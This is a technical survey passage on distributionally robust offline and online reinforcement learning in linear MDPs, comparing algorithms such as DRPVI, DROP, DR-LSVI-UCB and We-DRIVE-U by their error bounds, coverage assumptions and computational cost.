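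Kumar and colleagues justify the shared budget by comparing volumes. A ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25% of the smallest cube around it, and the share shrinks exponentially with the number of state-action pairs, so most of a rectangular set consists of corners where everything goes wrong at once. But volume is a poor measure of pessimism, because a $d$-rectangular set usually has zero volume inside its $(s,a)$-rectangular extension even though their worst cases are identical. For small budgets, one can estimate the effect on value directly. If $n$ pairs matter equally, a Euclidean budget $\beta$ gives each pair $\beta/\sqrt n$, whereas the rectangular set gives each the full $\beta$. The loss in value therefore shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt n$, or ten for a hundred pairs, which is a real gain but far from exponential.

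Whether these sets are tractable is still unsettled. Kumar and colleagues observe that the standard hardness proof needs a set with many linear constraints, which a single norm ball does not have. They call the problems "potentially tractable", but their observation does not provide a fast algorithm that always works. Their methods for evaluating a policy clearly outperformed brute-force search in experiments. For finding a good policy, they cite a gradient method that converges for any ambiguity set in order $1/\varepsilon^4$ iterations, provided that a separate method supplies the worst kernel at each iteration.

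The budget must also be small enough that no perturbed probability becomes negative. Taken literally, this condition excludes any nominal kernel with an impossible transition, because any reduction of a zero probability makes it negative. Most simulators have many such transitions. The formula also uses the full table of transition probabilities, so it does not yet extend to the large state spaces that linear features are meant for.

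## Learning a robust policy from logged data

A hospital that wants a better treatment policy usually has records of past patients but is not allowed to experiment on new ones. The learner then has a fixed log of $K$ episodes, collected by a behaviour policy $\pi^b$ in the nominal model, and must find a policy that performs well under transition kernels from which it has no data. For a $d$-rectangular set in TV distance, most of the tools are already available. Duality reduces each factor's worst case to a search over one ceiling $\alpha$, and ridge regression estimates the clipped averages in that search. In 2024, Liu and Xu combined these tools in Distributionally Robust Pessimistic Value Iteration (DRPVI).

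### The DRPVI algorithm

The inputs are the log, the features, the reward weights $\theta_h$, the radius $\rho$ and a multiplier $\beta$ of order $\sqrt d\,H$. DRPVI starts from $\hat V_{H+1}=0$ and works backwards. At each step $h=H,\dots,1$ it does the following:

1. Form the matrix $\Lambda_h=\lambda I+\sum_\tau\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^\top$ from the features recorded at step $h$.
2. For a ceiling $\alpha$, clip the estimated value of every recorded next state at $\alpha$ and regress the clipped values on the features: $\hat z_h(\alpha)=\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_\tau\phi_\tau[\hat V_{h+1}(s'_\tau)]_\alpha$.
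3. For each factor $i$, search for the best ceiling: $\hat\nu_{h,i}=\max_{\alpha\in[0,H]}\{\hat z_{h,i}(\alpha)-\rho\alpha\}$.
4. Add the reward and subtract a penalty for scarce data, $\hat Q_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h+\hat\nu_h\rangle-\Gamma_h(s,a)$, with
$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\sqrt{(\Lambda_h^{-1})_{ii}}\,,$$
and clip the result to $[0,H-h+1]$.
5. In each state take the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, and let that highest value be $\hat V_h(s)$.

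Step 3 uses the shorter form of the TV dual, which assumes a fail state. Trying many values of the ceiling $\alpha$ takes little computation, because changing $\alpha$ affects only the regression targets, so the inverse of $\Lambda_h$ can be reused.

### Two layers of caution

DRPVI lowers its value estimates twice, in step 3 for changed dynamics and in step 4 for scarce data. Neither reduction can replace the other. Suppose a log contains 1,000 trials of one gait, with falls in 5% of them, and four trials of another gait with no falls. A TV radius of $\rho$ lowers the estimated probability of staying upright by $\rho$ for both gaits, so the barely tried gait ranks higher, at $1-\rho$ against $0.95-\rho$. But even if its true fall probability were 0.3, four trials without a fall would occur 24% of the time. A penalty of $0.5/\sqrt n$ subtracts 0.25 for the gait with four trials and 0.016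 for the gait with 1,000, so the well-tried gait ranks higher. This penalty vanishes as the log grows, however, so it doesn't protect against changed dynamics such as a slippery floor.

The general principle comes from Blanchet and colleagues, who called it double pessimism in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their algorithm, P²MPO, builds a confidence region $\hat{\mathcal P}$ of kernels that fit the log and picks the policy that maximises

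$$J(\pi)=\inf_{P\in\hat{\mathcal P}}\;\inf_{\tilde P\in\mathcal U^\rho(P)}V_1^{\pi,\tilde P}(s_1).$$

The outer minimum accounts for uncertainty about the nominal model, and the inner one accounts for departures from it. For linear models, the region contains the kernels whose predicted averages stay close to the ridge-regression predictions for every value function in a class. The learner must then find the policy that maximises a minimum over an infinite family of kernels. Liu and Xu object that nobody can implement this without strong oracles, which are subroutines assumed to solve the hard optimisation. DRPVI replaces the outer minimum with the subtraction in step 4.

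### The error bound, term by term

Liu and Xu proved in 2024 that, with high probability,

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sup_{P\in\mathcal U^\rho(P^0)}\;\mathbb E^{\pi^\star,P}\big[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1)+\cdots+\Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\big],$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the best robust policy and $\Gamma_h$ is the penalty from step 4. In words: follow $\pi^\star$ through an episode under some kernel in the set, add up the penalties at every state and action it meets, and take the kernel that makes the expected total largest.

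A short derivation shows why the bound has this form. Call $r_h+\inf_q\mathbb E_q[\hat V_{h+1}]$ the exact backup, and suppose the regression misses it by at most $\Gamma_h$ everywhere. After the penalty, $\hat Q_h$ lies below the exact backup by somewhere between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$. By induction $\hat V_1$ is then no higher than the true robust value of $\hat\pi$, so the suboptimality is at most $V_1^{\star,\rho}-\hat V_1$. At the action that $\pi^\star$ takes, this gap obeys

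$$V_h^{\star,\rho}-\hat V_h\;\le\;\inf_q\mathbb E_q[V_{h+1}^{\star,\rho}]-\inf_q\mathbb E_q[\hat V_{h+1}]+2\Gamma_h\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\hat q}\big[V_{h+1}^{\star,\rho}-\hat V_{h+1}\big]+2\Gamma_h,$$

where $\hat q$ is the worst distribution for $\hat V_{h+1}$. Repeating the step up to the horizon adds up the penalties along the path of $\pi^\star$ under the kernel made of these $\hat q$. That kernel depends on the log through $\hat V$, and nobody knows it in advance, hence the supremum. Only $\pi^\star$ appears, not the other policies the learner might have chosen, because pessimism already protects against overrating those.

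The ordinary offline bound for linear MDPs has the same multiplier $\beta$ in its sharper versions, but it averages over only the nominal kernel and has the single matrix norm $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$ in place of the sum over features in $\Gamma_h$. An ordinary learner runs one regression and needs only the combination $\langle\phi,\hat w\rangle$ to be accurate, so errors in different coordinates can cancel. In DRPVI each factor has its own best ceiling, so $\hat\nu_h$ takes one coordinate from each of $d$ different regressions. Errors from these regressions may not cancel, so the proof adds them up feature by feature.

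The two measures can differ greatly. If a log contains only 10,000 records of the robot's fast gait, whose features are $(0.9,0.1)$, then with $\lambda=1$ the matrix norm at the fast gait is 0.01 and the sum over features is 0.20. Adding more of these records shrinks the norm further but leaves the sum at about 0.20, because the two factors can't be separated using records that all have the same features.

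The log can lack the information needed to choose a robust action, so the problem is not just a loose bound. In the earlier two-factor example, with outcomes worth 0, 4 and 10, an action that mixed the factors equally had a nominal mean of 4.2 and a $d$-rectangular worst case of 2.5 at $\rho=0.2$. If both factors instead equal the mixture, records of this action look the same, but its worst case is 2.2. A second action, with the same reward and its own factor, leaves the robot off balance with probability 0.8 and fallen with probability 0.2. Its nominal mean is 3.2 and its worst case is $0.6\times4=2.4$. An ordinary learner with plenty of records of both actions correctly picks the mixed one. A robust learner with the same records cannot determine which action is better, because the answer depends on how the mixture splits into factors. More records of these two actions would not help; the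 learner needs records of some state or action that mixes the first two factors in other proportions. A TV ball around each state-action pair would give the mixed action a worst case of 2.2 either way, so this difficulty comes from the $d$-rectangular shape.

If the log covers every feature direction, the rate no longer depends on the difference between the measures. Let $\kappa$ be the smallest eigenvalue, over all steps, of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ under the behaviour policy, and assume $\kappa>0$. Then every $\sqrt{(\Lambda_h^{-1})_{ii}}$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\kappa K}$, whichever kernel generates the path, and the bound becomes $\sqrt d\,H^2/\sqrt{\kappa K}$. Since the features sum to one, $\kappa$ is at most $1/d$, so the best rate this bound can give is $dH^2/\sqrt K$.

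The DRPVI theorem requires $K$ to exceed $20{,}449\,d^2H^2/\kappa$, which is about 8 billion episodes for $d=10$, $H=20$ and the best possible $\kappa$ of 0.1. Without constants and logarithms, the rate gives an error of 1 at 16 million episodes. The theorem therefore applies only at far more episodes than the rate alone would indicate are needed, and it is better read as a statement about how the error scales.

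### What variance weighting adds

Least squares gives every transition the same weight, although some next-step values are far noisier than others. If the value after a step has variance 1 on level ground and 100 on stairs, one level-ground transition estimates its average as precisely as a hundred stair transitions estimate theirs. Liu and Xu's second algorithm, VA-DRPVI, therefore gives noisier transitions less weight. It first runs DRPVI on an independent log to get rough value functions. It uses these to estimate the variance of the next-step value at each state and action, by regressing both the value and its square on the features and raising any variance estimate below 1 to 1. It then repeats the backward pass with each squared error divided by the estimated variance.

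Weighting keeps the form of the bound but replaces $\Lambda_h$ with a matrix in which each $\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^\top$ is divided by the corresponding variance, and it reduces the multiplier from order $\sqrt d\,H$ to order $\sqrt d$. This improves the bound by a factor of $H$ if every variance is at most 1, but gains nothing if every variance is near its maximum of order $H^2$, because the two changes then cancel. Robust values tend to have lower variance when the radius $\rho$ is large, which is why the bound quoted earlier contains the factor $\min\{1/\rho,H\}$.

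As first stated, VA-DRPVI needs a new variance estimate for every ceiling $\alpha$. An appendix shows that a single estimate for the unclipped value function gives the same guarantee with much less computation. VA-DRPVI's sample-size condition is stricter than DRPVI's. Its leading term, $d^2H^6/\kappa$, is 64 billion episodes in the same example, ignoring constant factors.

### DROP and partial coverage

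Wang, Shi and Chi (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*, independently developed nearly the same algorithm, called DROP. It uses the same $d$ searches and feature-by-feature penalty, and also estimates the reward weights from the log. The two approaches differ mainly in how their proofs handle the reuse of data. The standard proof gives a bound with an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ because $\hat V_{h+1}$ comes from the same episodes as the regression at step $h$. Liu and Xu avoid this factor by comparing $\hat V_{h+1}$ with a fixed reference function, which works once $K$ is large. DROP instead subsamples the log so that the data for different steps are independent.

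As a result, the main theorem for DROP has the same right-hand side as the DRPVI bound but needs no coverage assumption and no minimum $K$. If coverage is poor the bound is simply large. Wang and colleagues then derive a rate under partial coverage, which requires the log to cover only what $\pi^\star$ would use. Write $M_h$ for the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ in the log's distribution at step $h$. When $M_h$ is invertible, their coverage coefficient works out to

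$$C_{\mathrm{rob}}=d\,\max_{h,\,i,\,P\in\mathcal U^\rho(P^0)}\;\min\Big\{\mathbb E^{\pi^\star,P}[\phi_i^2],\,\tfrac1d\Big\}\,(M_h^{-1})_{ii},$$

or 1 if that is larger. The minimum measures how much $\pi^\star$ relies on feature $i$ under the kernel $P$, and $(M_h^{-1})_{ii}$ measures how poorly the log isolates that feature. The suboptimality is then of order $dH^2\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{rob}}/K}$. P²MPO has $d^2H^2/\sqrt K$ times a coverage constant of its own, and after converting one constant into the other, Wang and colleagues find that DROP needs fewer episodes by a factor of at least $d$.

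This corollary requires $K$ to be at least of order $1/d_{\min}$, up to logarithms, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability with which the behaviour policy visits any state-action pair at a given step. If the log's distribution spreads over $N$ pairs, then $d_{\min}\le1/N$, so the corollary applies only after about $N$ episodes, which conflicts with the purpose of linear features. With continuous states, no single pair has positive probability and the condition has no clear meaning. The main theorem does not require this condition.

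DROP-V, a variance-weighted version of DROP, has a bound of the same form as VA-DRPVI's. The bound requires full coverage and $\sqrt d\ge H$, so at $H=20$ it applies only to problems with at least 400 features. Liu and Xu's guarantees don't require $\sqrt d\ge H$, but they all assume full coverage, so DROP's theory is more useful when the log has gaps.

### The first bounds and their flaws

In *Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2022) gave the first finite-sample bounds for this problem, using KL divergence. They summarise the errors of DRVI-L, their algorithm for full coverage, and PDRVI-L, their pessimistic algorithm for partial coverage, as $\sqrt{d/K}$ and $\sqrt{d^3/K}$ respectively. This summary omits the factor $e^{H/\underline\lambda}$, which appears in both theorems, where $\underline\lambda$ is the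 assumed lower limit on the KL dual variable. The $\sqrt d$ also understates the dependence on $d$ because it treats $\kappa$ as a constant. Since $\kappa$ is at most $1/d$, the actual dependence is at least $d$, the same as in DRPVI.

In these algorithms, the KL dual requires the logarithm of a regression estimate. Ridge regression pulls that estimate towards zero, where the logarithm diverges, so Ma and colleagues regress $e^{-V/\lambda}-1$ and add the 1 back afterwards. With little data, the logarithm then moves towards $\log 1=0$, which corresponds to a next-step value of about zero, a sensible default for a cautious learner. The logarithm is still undefined when a regression coefficient is below $-1$.

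Liu and Xu report that the proofs of the two lemmas that break the suboptimality into parts, and of the theorems themselves, are flawed. They also call the assumption on the dual variable ambiguous and possibly too strong to be realistic. They do not say what the flaws are, but one is easy to find. The first lemma's proof replaces the difference of two worst cases with the worst case of the difference:

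$$\inf_q\mathbb E_q[f]-\inf_q\mathbb E_q[g]\;=\;\inf_q\mathbb E_q[f-g].$$

This is false. Suppose the set contains two distributions, under which $f$ averages 1 and 0 and $g$ averages 0 and 1. Then the left side is 0 and the right side is $-1$. The correct step is the inequality in the derivation above, which uses the distribution that is worst for one of the functions to average both. This correction changes the coverage requirement. The partial-coverage condition in Ma and colleagues averages over the path of $\pi^\star$ without specifying a kernel, but the corrected argument needs coverage under every kernel in the set. With full coverage the error may be harmless, since the regression is then accurate everywhere. But other flaws have been reported in the proofs of the theorems, so neither rate is established.

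The experiments do not depend on the proofs. Ma and colleagues trained policies for exercising an American put option, which is the right to sell at a fixed price at any time over 20 steps. The training data were 1,000 simulated price paths on which the price was equally likely to rise or fall. The robust policies earned more than the ordinary one when the probability of a rise was above 0.55 in testing. With the smallest radius, 0.01, the robust policy also did about as well as the ordinary one in the original simulator. With 61 features, training took under 10 seconds, compared with more than 1,000 for an older method that solves a separate robust problem for every recorded state and action. One small benchmark is weak evidence of how well the policies would perform in robotics or medicine, but the speedup should carry over because it comes from the algorithm's structure.

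The rates in the table below omit logarithmic factors and constants, including those that measure coverage. The rates for full coverage are for $\kappa$ of order $1/d$.

| Algorithm | Distance | Assumptions on the data | Suboptimality | Can it be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRVI-L (2022) | KL | Full coverage; dual variable at least $\underline\lambda$ | $dH^{3/2}\sqrt{\underline\lambda}\,e^{H/\underline\lambda}/\sqrt K$ for small $\underline\lambda$; flawed proof | Yes |
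| PDRVI-L (2022) | KL | Coverage of $\pi^\star$, kernel unspecified; dual variable at least $\underline\lambda$ | $d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{\underline\lambda}\,e^{H/\underline\lambda}/\sqrt K$ for small $\underline\lambda$; flawed proof | Yes |
| P²MPO (2023) | TV | Coverage of $\pi^\star$ under every kernel in the set | $d^2H^2/\sqrt K$ | No practical method |
| P²MPO (2023) | KL | The same; dual variable at least $\underline\lambda$ | $d^2H^2e^{H/\underline\lambda}/(\rho\sqrt K)$ | No practical method |
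| DRPVI (2024) | TV | Full coverage | $dH^2/\sqrt K$ | Yes |
| VA-DRPVI (2024) | TV | Full coverage; a second, independent log | $dH\min\{1/\rho,H\}/\sqrt K$ | Yes |
| DROP (2024) | TV | Coverage of $\pi^\star$ under every kernel in the set | $dH^2/\sqrt K$ | Yes |
| DROP-V (2024) | TV | Full coverage; $d\ge H^2$ | At most $dH^2/\sqrt K$ | Yes |

The regularised method of Tang and colleagues, which is not in the table, also uses the feature-by-feature penalty. Its worst case under KL divergence has a closed form, so it can be computed without a search.

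### Coverage as the practical obstacle

Ordinary offline learning with pessimism needs records of the states that the best policy visits in the nominal model, while robust learning needs records of those it would visit after the dynamics change. A log from the nominal model may contain hardly any records of the latter states.

For example, a robot walks for three steps, earning 1 at each step if it is steady and 0 if it is off balance. In the simulator, a steady robot always stays steady. A robot that is off balance can sidestep or crouch, but only one of these restores its balance. The log contains only steady walking, which is enough for ordinary learning because the best policy never loses its balance. With a TV radius of 0.2, the adversary knocks the robot off balance after the first step with probability 0.2. The robust value is then 2.60 with the right recovery and 2.44 with the wrong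 one. The log would be identical whichever recovery were right, so any algorithm can only guess, and guessing loses 0.08 of robust value on average however many episodes the log contains.

Making the event possible in the simulator is of limited help if the event remains rare. If a steady robot lost its balance with probability 0.001, 1,000 episodes would contain about one recovery at the second step, but under the worst kernel the robot would need to recover in about 201 of them. For general ambiguity sets, Blanchet and colleagues measure coverage by the average squared ratio between how often $\pi^\star$ visits each state and action under a shifted kernel and how often they appear in the log. Here the average is about 41, even if the logged robot always chose the right recovery, compared with 1 for ordinary learning from the same log. The number of episodes in their bound grows in proportion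 to this average.

Liu and Xu wrote in 2024 that coverage assumptions can be neither verified nor guaranteed in practice. This is true of partial coverage, because the condition depends on $\pi^\star$, which the learner is trying to find, and on visits under kernels that produced none of the data. Full coverage can be checked, since the smallest eigenvalue of $\Lambda_h/K$ directly estimates $\kappa$, but it is hard to obtain. The behaviour policy must have tried poor actions often enough to learn about them, and doctors, for example, avoid prescribing treatments they think are bad.

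Even with full coverage, the learner can predict what happens in a state it has never seen only through the features, and it cannot use the log to test whether the features describe that state correctly. Liu and Xu therefore exclude shifts that introduce states the nominal model never reaches, and they conjecture that a policy learned from nominal data alone could be arbitrarily bad under such a shift. Both of their lower bounds depend on coverage over the whole ambiguity set, so no algorithm can avoid this requirement.

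The learner can check $\hat V_1(s_1)$, which the derivation above shows is, with high probability, a lower bound on the robust value of the learned policy. For DROP, this holds without any coverage assumption. A low value indicates poor data, an unfavorable ambiguity set or both. However, the penalties in the theorems are too large for the bound to be much use at ordinary sample sizes. DROP's multiplier is $6H\sqrt{d\log(3HK/\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With $d=10$, $H=20$, $\delta=0.05$ and a million episodes spread evenly over the features, the penalty is about 5.5 per step. The reward per step is at most 1, so every value estimate is clipped to zero and the policy is arbitrary. A practitioner has to choose a much smaller multiplier by trial and error, and then $\hat V_1(s_1)$ is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. Liu and Xu give the difficulty of securing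 coverage in a fixed log as their reason for studying learners that collect their own data.

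## Learning a robust policy by interaction

An online learner chooses its own actions, so it can collect much of the data that a fixed dataset lacks. But it acts only in the nominal environment and cannot visit states that are unreachable there. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can make robust learning impossible. For TV balls around the transition distribution of each state-action pair, it constructs two environments such that every algorithm has regret of order at least $\rho HK$ over $K$ episodes in one of them. The average suboptimality there therefore stays at least of order $\rho H$, however many episodes the learner runs.

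### Two environments that produce the same data

Each environment in the hard pair has two states, which for the robot can be called "steady" and "off balance". A steady robot earns 1 per step and, in the simulator, stays steady whatever it does. An off-balance robot earns nothing and can sidestep or crouch. Suppose sidestepping restores its balance with probability 0.9 and crouching with probability 0.3 in the first environment, and these probabilities are reversed in the second. Every episode starts with a steady robot, so the two simulators generate identical data.

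With a TV radius of 0.1, the adversary knocks a steady robot off balance with probability 0.1 at each step and lowers both recovery probabilities by 0.1. Over 20 steps, the right recovery gives a robust value of 17.9 and the wrong one 14.4. A policy that chooses between the two recoveries with equal probability loses about 1 in both environments. The loss is of order $\rho H$ because the adversary unbalances the robot about $\rho H$ times per episode, and each poor recovery lowers the value by a roughly fixed amount. A learner that could query the simulator at any state would avoid this loss, since it could sample transitions from "off balance" and soon learn which recovery works.

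Liu, Wang and Xu (2024), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to linear models with $d$-rectangular sets. Their proof gives the two environments different features, but the learner is supposed to know the features, so it could tell the environments apart. An easy fix is to use one feature for "steady" and one for each action when off balance, and to swap the two recovery distributions instead of the features. The features are then the same in both environments, and the two factors that differ never generate any data.

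A 2022 paper by Dong and colleagues claimed regret of order $\sqrt K$ for TV balls when the simulator can move from any state to any other. Lu and colleagues report that its proof misuses a lemma, which invalidates the bound. They also warn that even a reachable state can cause trouble if the simulator visits it very rarely and the deployment environment visits it often.

### What a fail state changes

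The fail-state assumption, introduced earlier to simplify the TV dual, also removes this obstacle. Suppose $V(s_f)=0$ and no state has a lower value. For $\rho<1$, the dual can then be rearranged into

$$\inf_{D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,P^0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[V]=(1-\rho)\,\inf\Big\{\mathbb E_P[V]\;:\;P(s')\le\frac{P^0(s')}{1-\rho}\ \text{ for all } s'\Big\}.$$

The adversary sends probability $\rho$ to the fail state. The rest follows a distribution in which each probability is at most $1/(1-\rho)$ times its nominal value. In the earlier example with outcomes worth 0, 4 and 10, the worst case at $\rho=0.2$ was 4.6. This equals 0.8 times 5.75, the lowest possible mean when no probability can exceed 1.25 times its nominal value.

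Multiplying the two factors shows that no state except the fail state receives more probability than it has in the nominal model. Under some worst-case kernel, a policy therefore visits every other state at most as often as it does in the simulator. Nominal data are enough because the learner has nothing left to learn about the fail state. The same holds for each factor of a $d$-rectangular set.

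Adding a fail state to the hard pair makes the problem learnable, but the robot still does not learn how to recover. The adversary's best choice is now to break the robot outright, which lowers the robust value from 17.9 to 8.8 and makes it independent of the choice of recovery. If the real floor only unbalances the robot, the learned policy's choice of recovery is therefore arbitrary. The guarantee of 8.8 still holds, but the policy may earn much less than one that recovers correctly.

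The assumption is therefore credible when the worst possible outcome is permanent, gives no reward and is recognisable to the learner. It holds for a robot that breaks when it falls, but not for one that can get up again. Lu and colleagues use a weaker condition, requiring only that the best robust value be zero in some state. They note that it suits tasks with sparse rewards and apply it to an inventory problem with an absorbing emergency state. Neither condition holds for a business whose worst week is followed by an ordinary one.

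### DR-LSVI-UCB

Liu and Xu gave the first online algorithm with a finite-sample guarantee for $d$-rectangular linear models in 2024. DR-LSVI-UCB is a robust version of LSVI-UCB, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, whose name stands for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds. In episode $k$ it does the following:

1. Working backwards from the last step, run the regressions and ceiling searches of DRPVI, the offline algorithm, with the previous $k-1$ episodes as the log. At each step $h$ this gives the worst-case weights $\hat\nu_h$.
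2. Where DRPVI subtracts a penalty, add an exploration bonus of the same form: $\hat Q_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h+\hat\nu_h\rangle+\Gamma_h(s,a)$, with
$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\sqrt{(\Lambda_h^{-1})_{ii}}\,.$$
Clip the result to $[0,H-h+1]$, set it to 0 at the fail state, and pass the highest value in each state, $\hat V_h(s)$, back to the step before.
3. Run the policy $\pi^k$ that takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$ for one episode in the nominal environment, and add the transitions to the data.

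An online learner adds $\Gamma_h$ as a bonus, whereas an offline learner subtracts it, because an online learner should try actions it knows little about instead of avoiding them. Trying an action with a large bonus either shows that the action is good or produces data that shrink the bonus. The bonus is a sum of $d$ separate error estimates because $\hat\nu_h$ still takes each of its $d$ coordinates from a separate regression.

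The analysis rests on $\hat V_h$ being, with high probability, at least the best robust value. The suboptimality of $\pi^k$ is then at most $\hat V_1-V_1^{\pi^k,\rho}$. Let $\alpha_i$ be the best ceiling for $\hat V_{h+1}$ and factor $i$, and write $V^{\pi^k}_{h+1}$ for the robust value of $\pi^k$ at the next step. Using the same ceilings for $V^{\pi^k}_{h+1}$ can only understate its worst case, so

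$$\inf_q\mathbb E_q[\hat V_{h+1}]-\inf_q\mathbb E_q[V^{\pi^k}_{h+1}]\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i\,\mathbb E_{\mu_{h,i}^0}\big([\hat V_{h+1}]_{\alpha_i}-[V^{\pi^k}_{h+1}]_{\alpha_i}\big)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{P_h^0}\big[\hat V_{h+1}-V^{\pi^k}_{h+1}\big].$$

The terms $\rho\alpha_i$ cancel, and clipping two ordered functions at the same level cannot widen the gap between them. Errors therefore accumulate along the nominal kernel, which generates the learner's episodes, whereas in the offline bound they accumulated along an unobserved worst-case path.

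With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average suboptimality over $K$ episodes is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2H^3\log(3/\delta)}{K}}+2B_K,$$

where $B_K$ is the total bonus that the learner collects in an episode, averaged over all the episodes. The first term covers the luck of the particular episodes. Liu and Xu point out that a practitioner can compute the second after training, although $\beta$ contains a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

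### Why the bonus may not shrink

To turn this into a rate, the average bonus has to go to zero. In ordinary linear MDPs the bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, and the elliptical potential lemma does the work. For feature vectors of length at most 1 and $\lambda=1$, it states that

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\phi_k^\top\Lambda_k^{-1}\phi_k\;\le\;2d\log(1+K/d).$$

Each new observation multiplies the determinant of $\Lambda$ by $1+\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$. The determinant can grow only polynomially in $K$, so $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ can be large for only a few observations. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ is then at most of order $\sqrt{d/K}$, up to logarithmic factors.

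The lemma does not bound the robust bonus, because $\sum_i\phi_i\sqrt{(\Lambda^{-1})_{ii}}$ can stay large in a direction that the learner has tried many times. In the section on logged data, for example, more records of the fast gait left the sum near 0.20.

A better proof would not remove this difficulty in general. One of the two actions in that section mixed two factors equally. Its worst case was 2.5 or 2.2, depending on how the mixture split into factors, and the other action's was 2.4. If no state or action separates the two factors, the learner sees the same nominal data under either split. A learner that picks the mixed action with probability $a$ loses $0.1(1-a)$ per episode in the first case and $0.2a$ in the second, so in one of them it loses at least about 0.067 per episode, however many episodes it runs. This example has a fail state, "fallen", so a fail state alone does not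 make $d$-rectangular sets learnable online.

Liu and Xu show that tabular problems avoid this difficulty. With one feature per state-action pair, the sum over features equals the ordinary measure, so the lemma applies. The average suboptimality is then of order $H^2(SA)^{3/2}/\sqrt K$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions, which matches LSVI-UCB.

### The price of exploratory features

For general features, Liu and Xu add an assumption. There must be a $\kappa>0$ such that, for every policy $\pi$ and every step $h$,

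$$\mathbb E_{\pi,P^0}\big[\phi(s_h,a_h)\,\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top\big]\succeq\kappa I ,$$

which means that the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix on the left is at least $\kappa$. As in the offline case, $\kappa$ is at most $1/d$. But the offline condition concerned one behaviour policy, whereas this one concerns all of them, including policies that deliberately do badly. The environment itself must push every policy through all the feature directions.

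Few environments satisfy this assumption. If every episode starts in the same state, a deterministic policy produces a single feature vector at the first step, so the matrix has rank one and the assumption fails for any $d\ge2$. The small simulated problem on which Liu and Xu test their algorithm always starts in the same state, so the theorem that gives the rate does not cover it. A fail state can also make $\kappa$ very small. If a policy makes the robot fall with probability 0.5 at each step, the robot is still upright at step 20 in about one episode in 500,000, and $\kappa$ can be no larger than that fraction.

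The assumption also makes the exploration bonus largely redundant, because if every policy covers all directions, a learner that always followed its current best guess would also collect adequate data. We therefore learn little from the theorem with the final rate about whether the bonus explores well. The bound in terms of collected bonuses, which does not need the assumption, is more informative.

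Under the assumption, Liu and Xu obtain a rate of $dH^2/(\kappa\sqrt K)$, or $d^2H^2/\sqrt K$ when $\kappa$ is of order $1/d$. They observe that this is worse than the rate of LSVI-UCB by a factor of $\sqrt d$ and leave open whether that factor is necessary. The factor is unnecessary for large $K$. After enough episodes, every eigenvalue of $\Lambda_h$ is at least about $\kappa k/2$, so each $\sqrt{(\Lambda_h^{-1})_{ii}}$ is at most about $\sqrt{2/(\kappa k)}$. Since the features sum to one, the bonus is at most about $\beta\sqrt{2/(\kappa k)}$. With $\beta$ of order $dH$, summing over steps and averaging over episodes gives $dH^2/\sqrt{\kappa K}$, which is $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$ when $\kappa$ is of order $1/d$. Liu and colleagues use this argument for their own algorithm later in 2024, though they compare their result with the older figure of $d^2$.

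### We-DRIVE-U

That algorithm, We-DRIVE-U, keeps the backward pass and the form of the bonus but changes three things.

We-DRIVE-U weights the regressions by variance, as VA-DRPVI does offline, and its multiplier $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt d$ instead of $dH$. The offline method could estimate variances from a second, independent log. An online learner has to set a transition's weight when the transition occurs, while its value estimates are still poor, and keep that weight in all later episodes. We-DRIVE-U therefore adds allowances for error to the estimated variance and keeps the total at or above 1. It also raises the estimate for transitions whose features are still unfamiliar.

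One of these allowances requires a bound on the distance between the current value estimate and the true robust value. To get it, We-DRIVE-U runs a second backward pass that subtracts a penalty instead of adding a bonus. The true value lies between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates, so the gap between them bounds the error. Old weights remain valid because the optimistic estimate never rises from one update to the next and the pessimistic one never falls. We-DRIVE-U uses only the optimistic estimate to choose actions.

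The third change is that We-DRIVE-U recomputes its policy only if, at some step, the determinant of the weighted matrix that replaces $\Lambda_h$ has at least doubled since the last update. The determinant measures the information collected so far. With one feature per state-action pair and unit weights, it is the product of the visit counts, each increased by $\lambda$. Waiting for it to double inflates the bonus by less than a factor of two, and there can be only about $d\log(1+H^2K)$ doublings per step.

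| | DR-LSVI-UCB | We-DRIVE-U |
|---|---|---|
| Average suboptimality, $\kappa$ of order $1/d$ | $d^2H^2/\sqrt K$ as published; $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$ for large $K$ | $(dH\min\{1/\rho,H\}+H^{3/2})/\sqrt K+d^{15}H^{13}/K$ |
| Policy switches | $K$ | $dH\log(1+H^2K)$ |
| Searches for the best ceiling | $dHK$ | $2d^2H^2\log(1+H^2K)$ |

The search counts that Liu and colleagues give for DR-LSVI-UCB and We-DRIVE-U both omit one factor of $H$. Each update works through all $H$ steps, with $d$ searches per step for DR-LSVI-UCB and $2d$ for We-DRIVE-U, which makes two backward passes.

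For $d=10$, $H=20$ and a million episodes, We-DRIVE-U switches policy at most about 5,700 times (with the logarithm in the bound taken to base 2) and needs about 2.3 million searches instead of 200 million. At 10,000 episodes, the bound is 1.8 million searches instead of 2 million, so a large saving is guaranteed only in long runs. In practice the saving may come sooner, since We-DRIVE-U switched policy about 24 times in simulations of 200 episodes. Fewer switches also help when each new policy needs approval, as a treatment protocol would.

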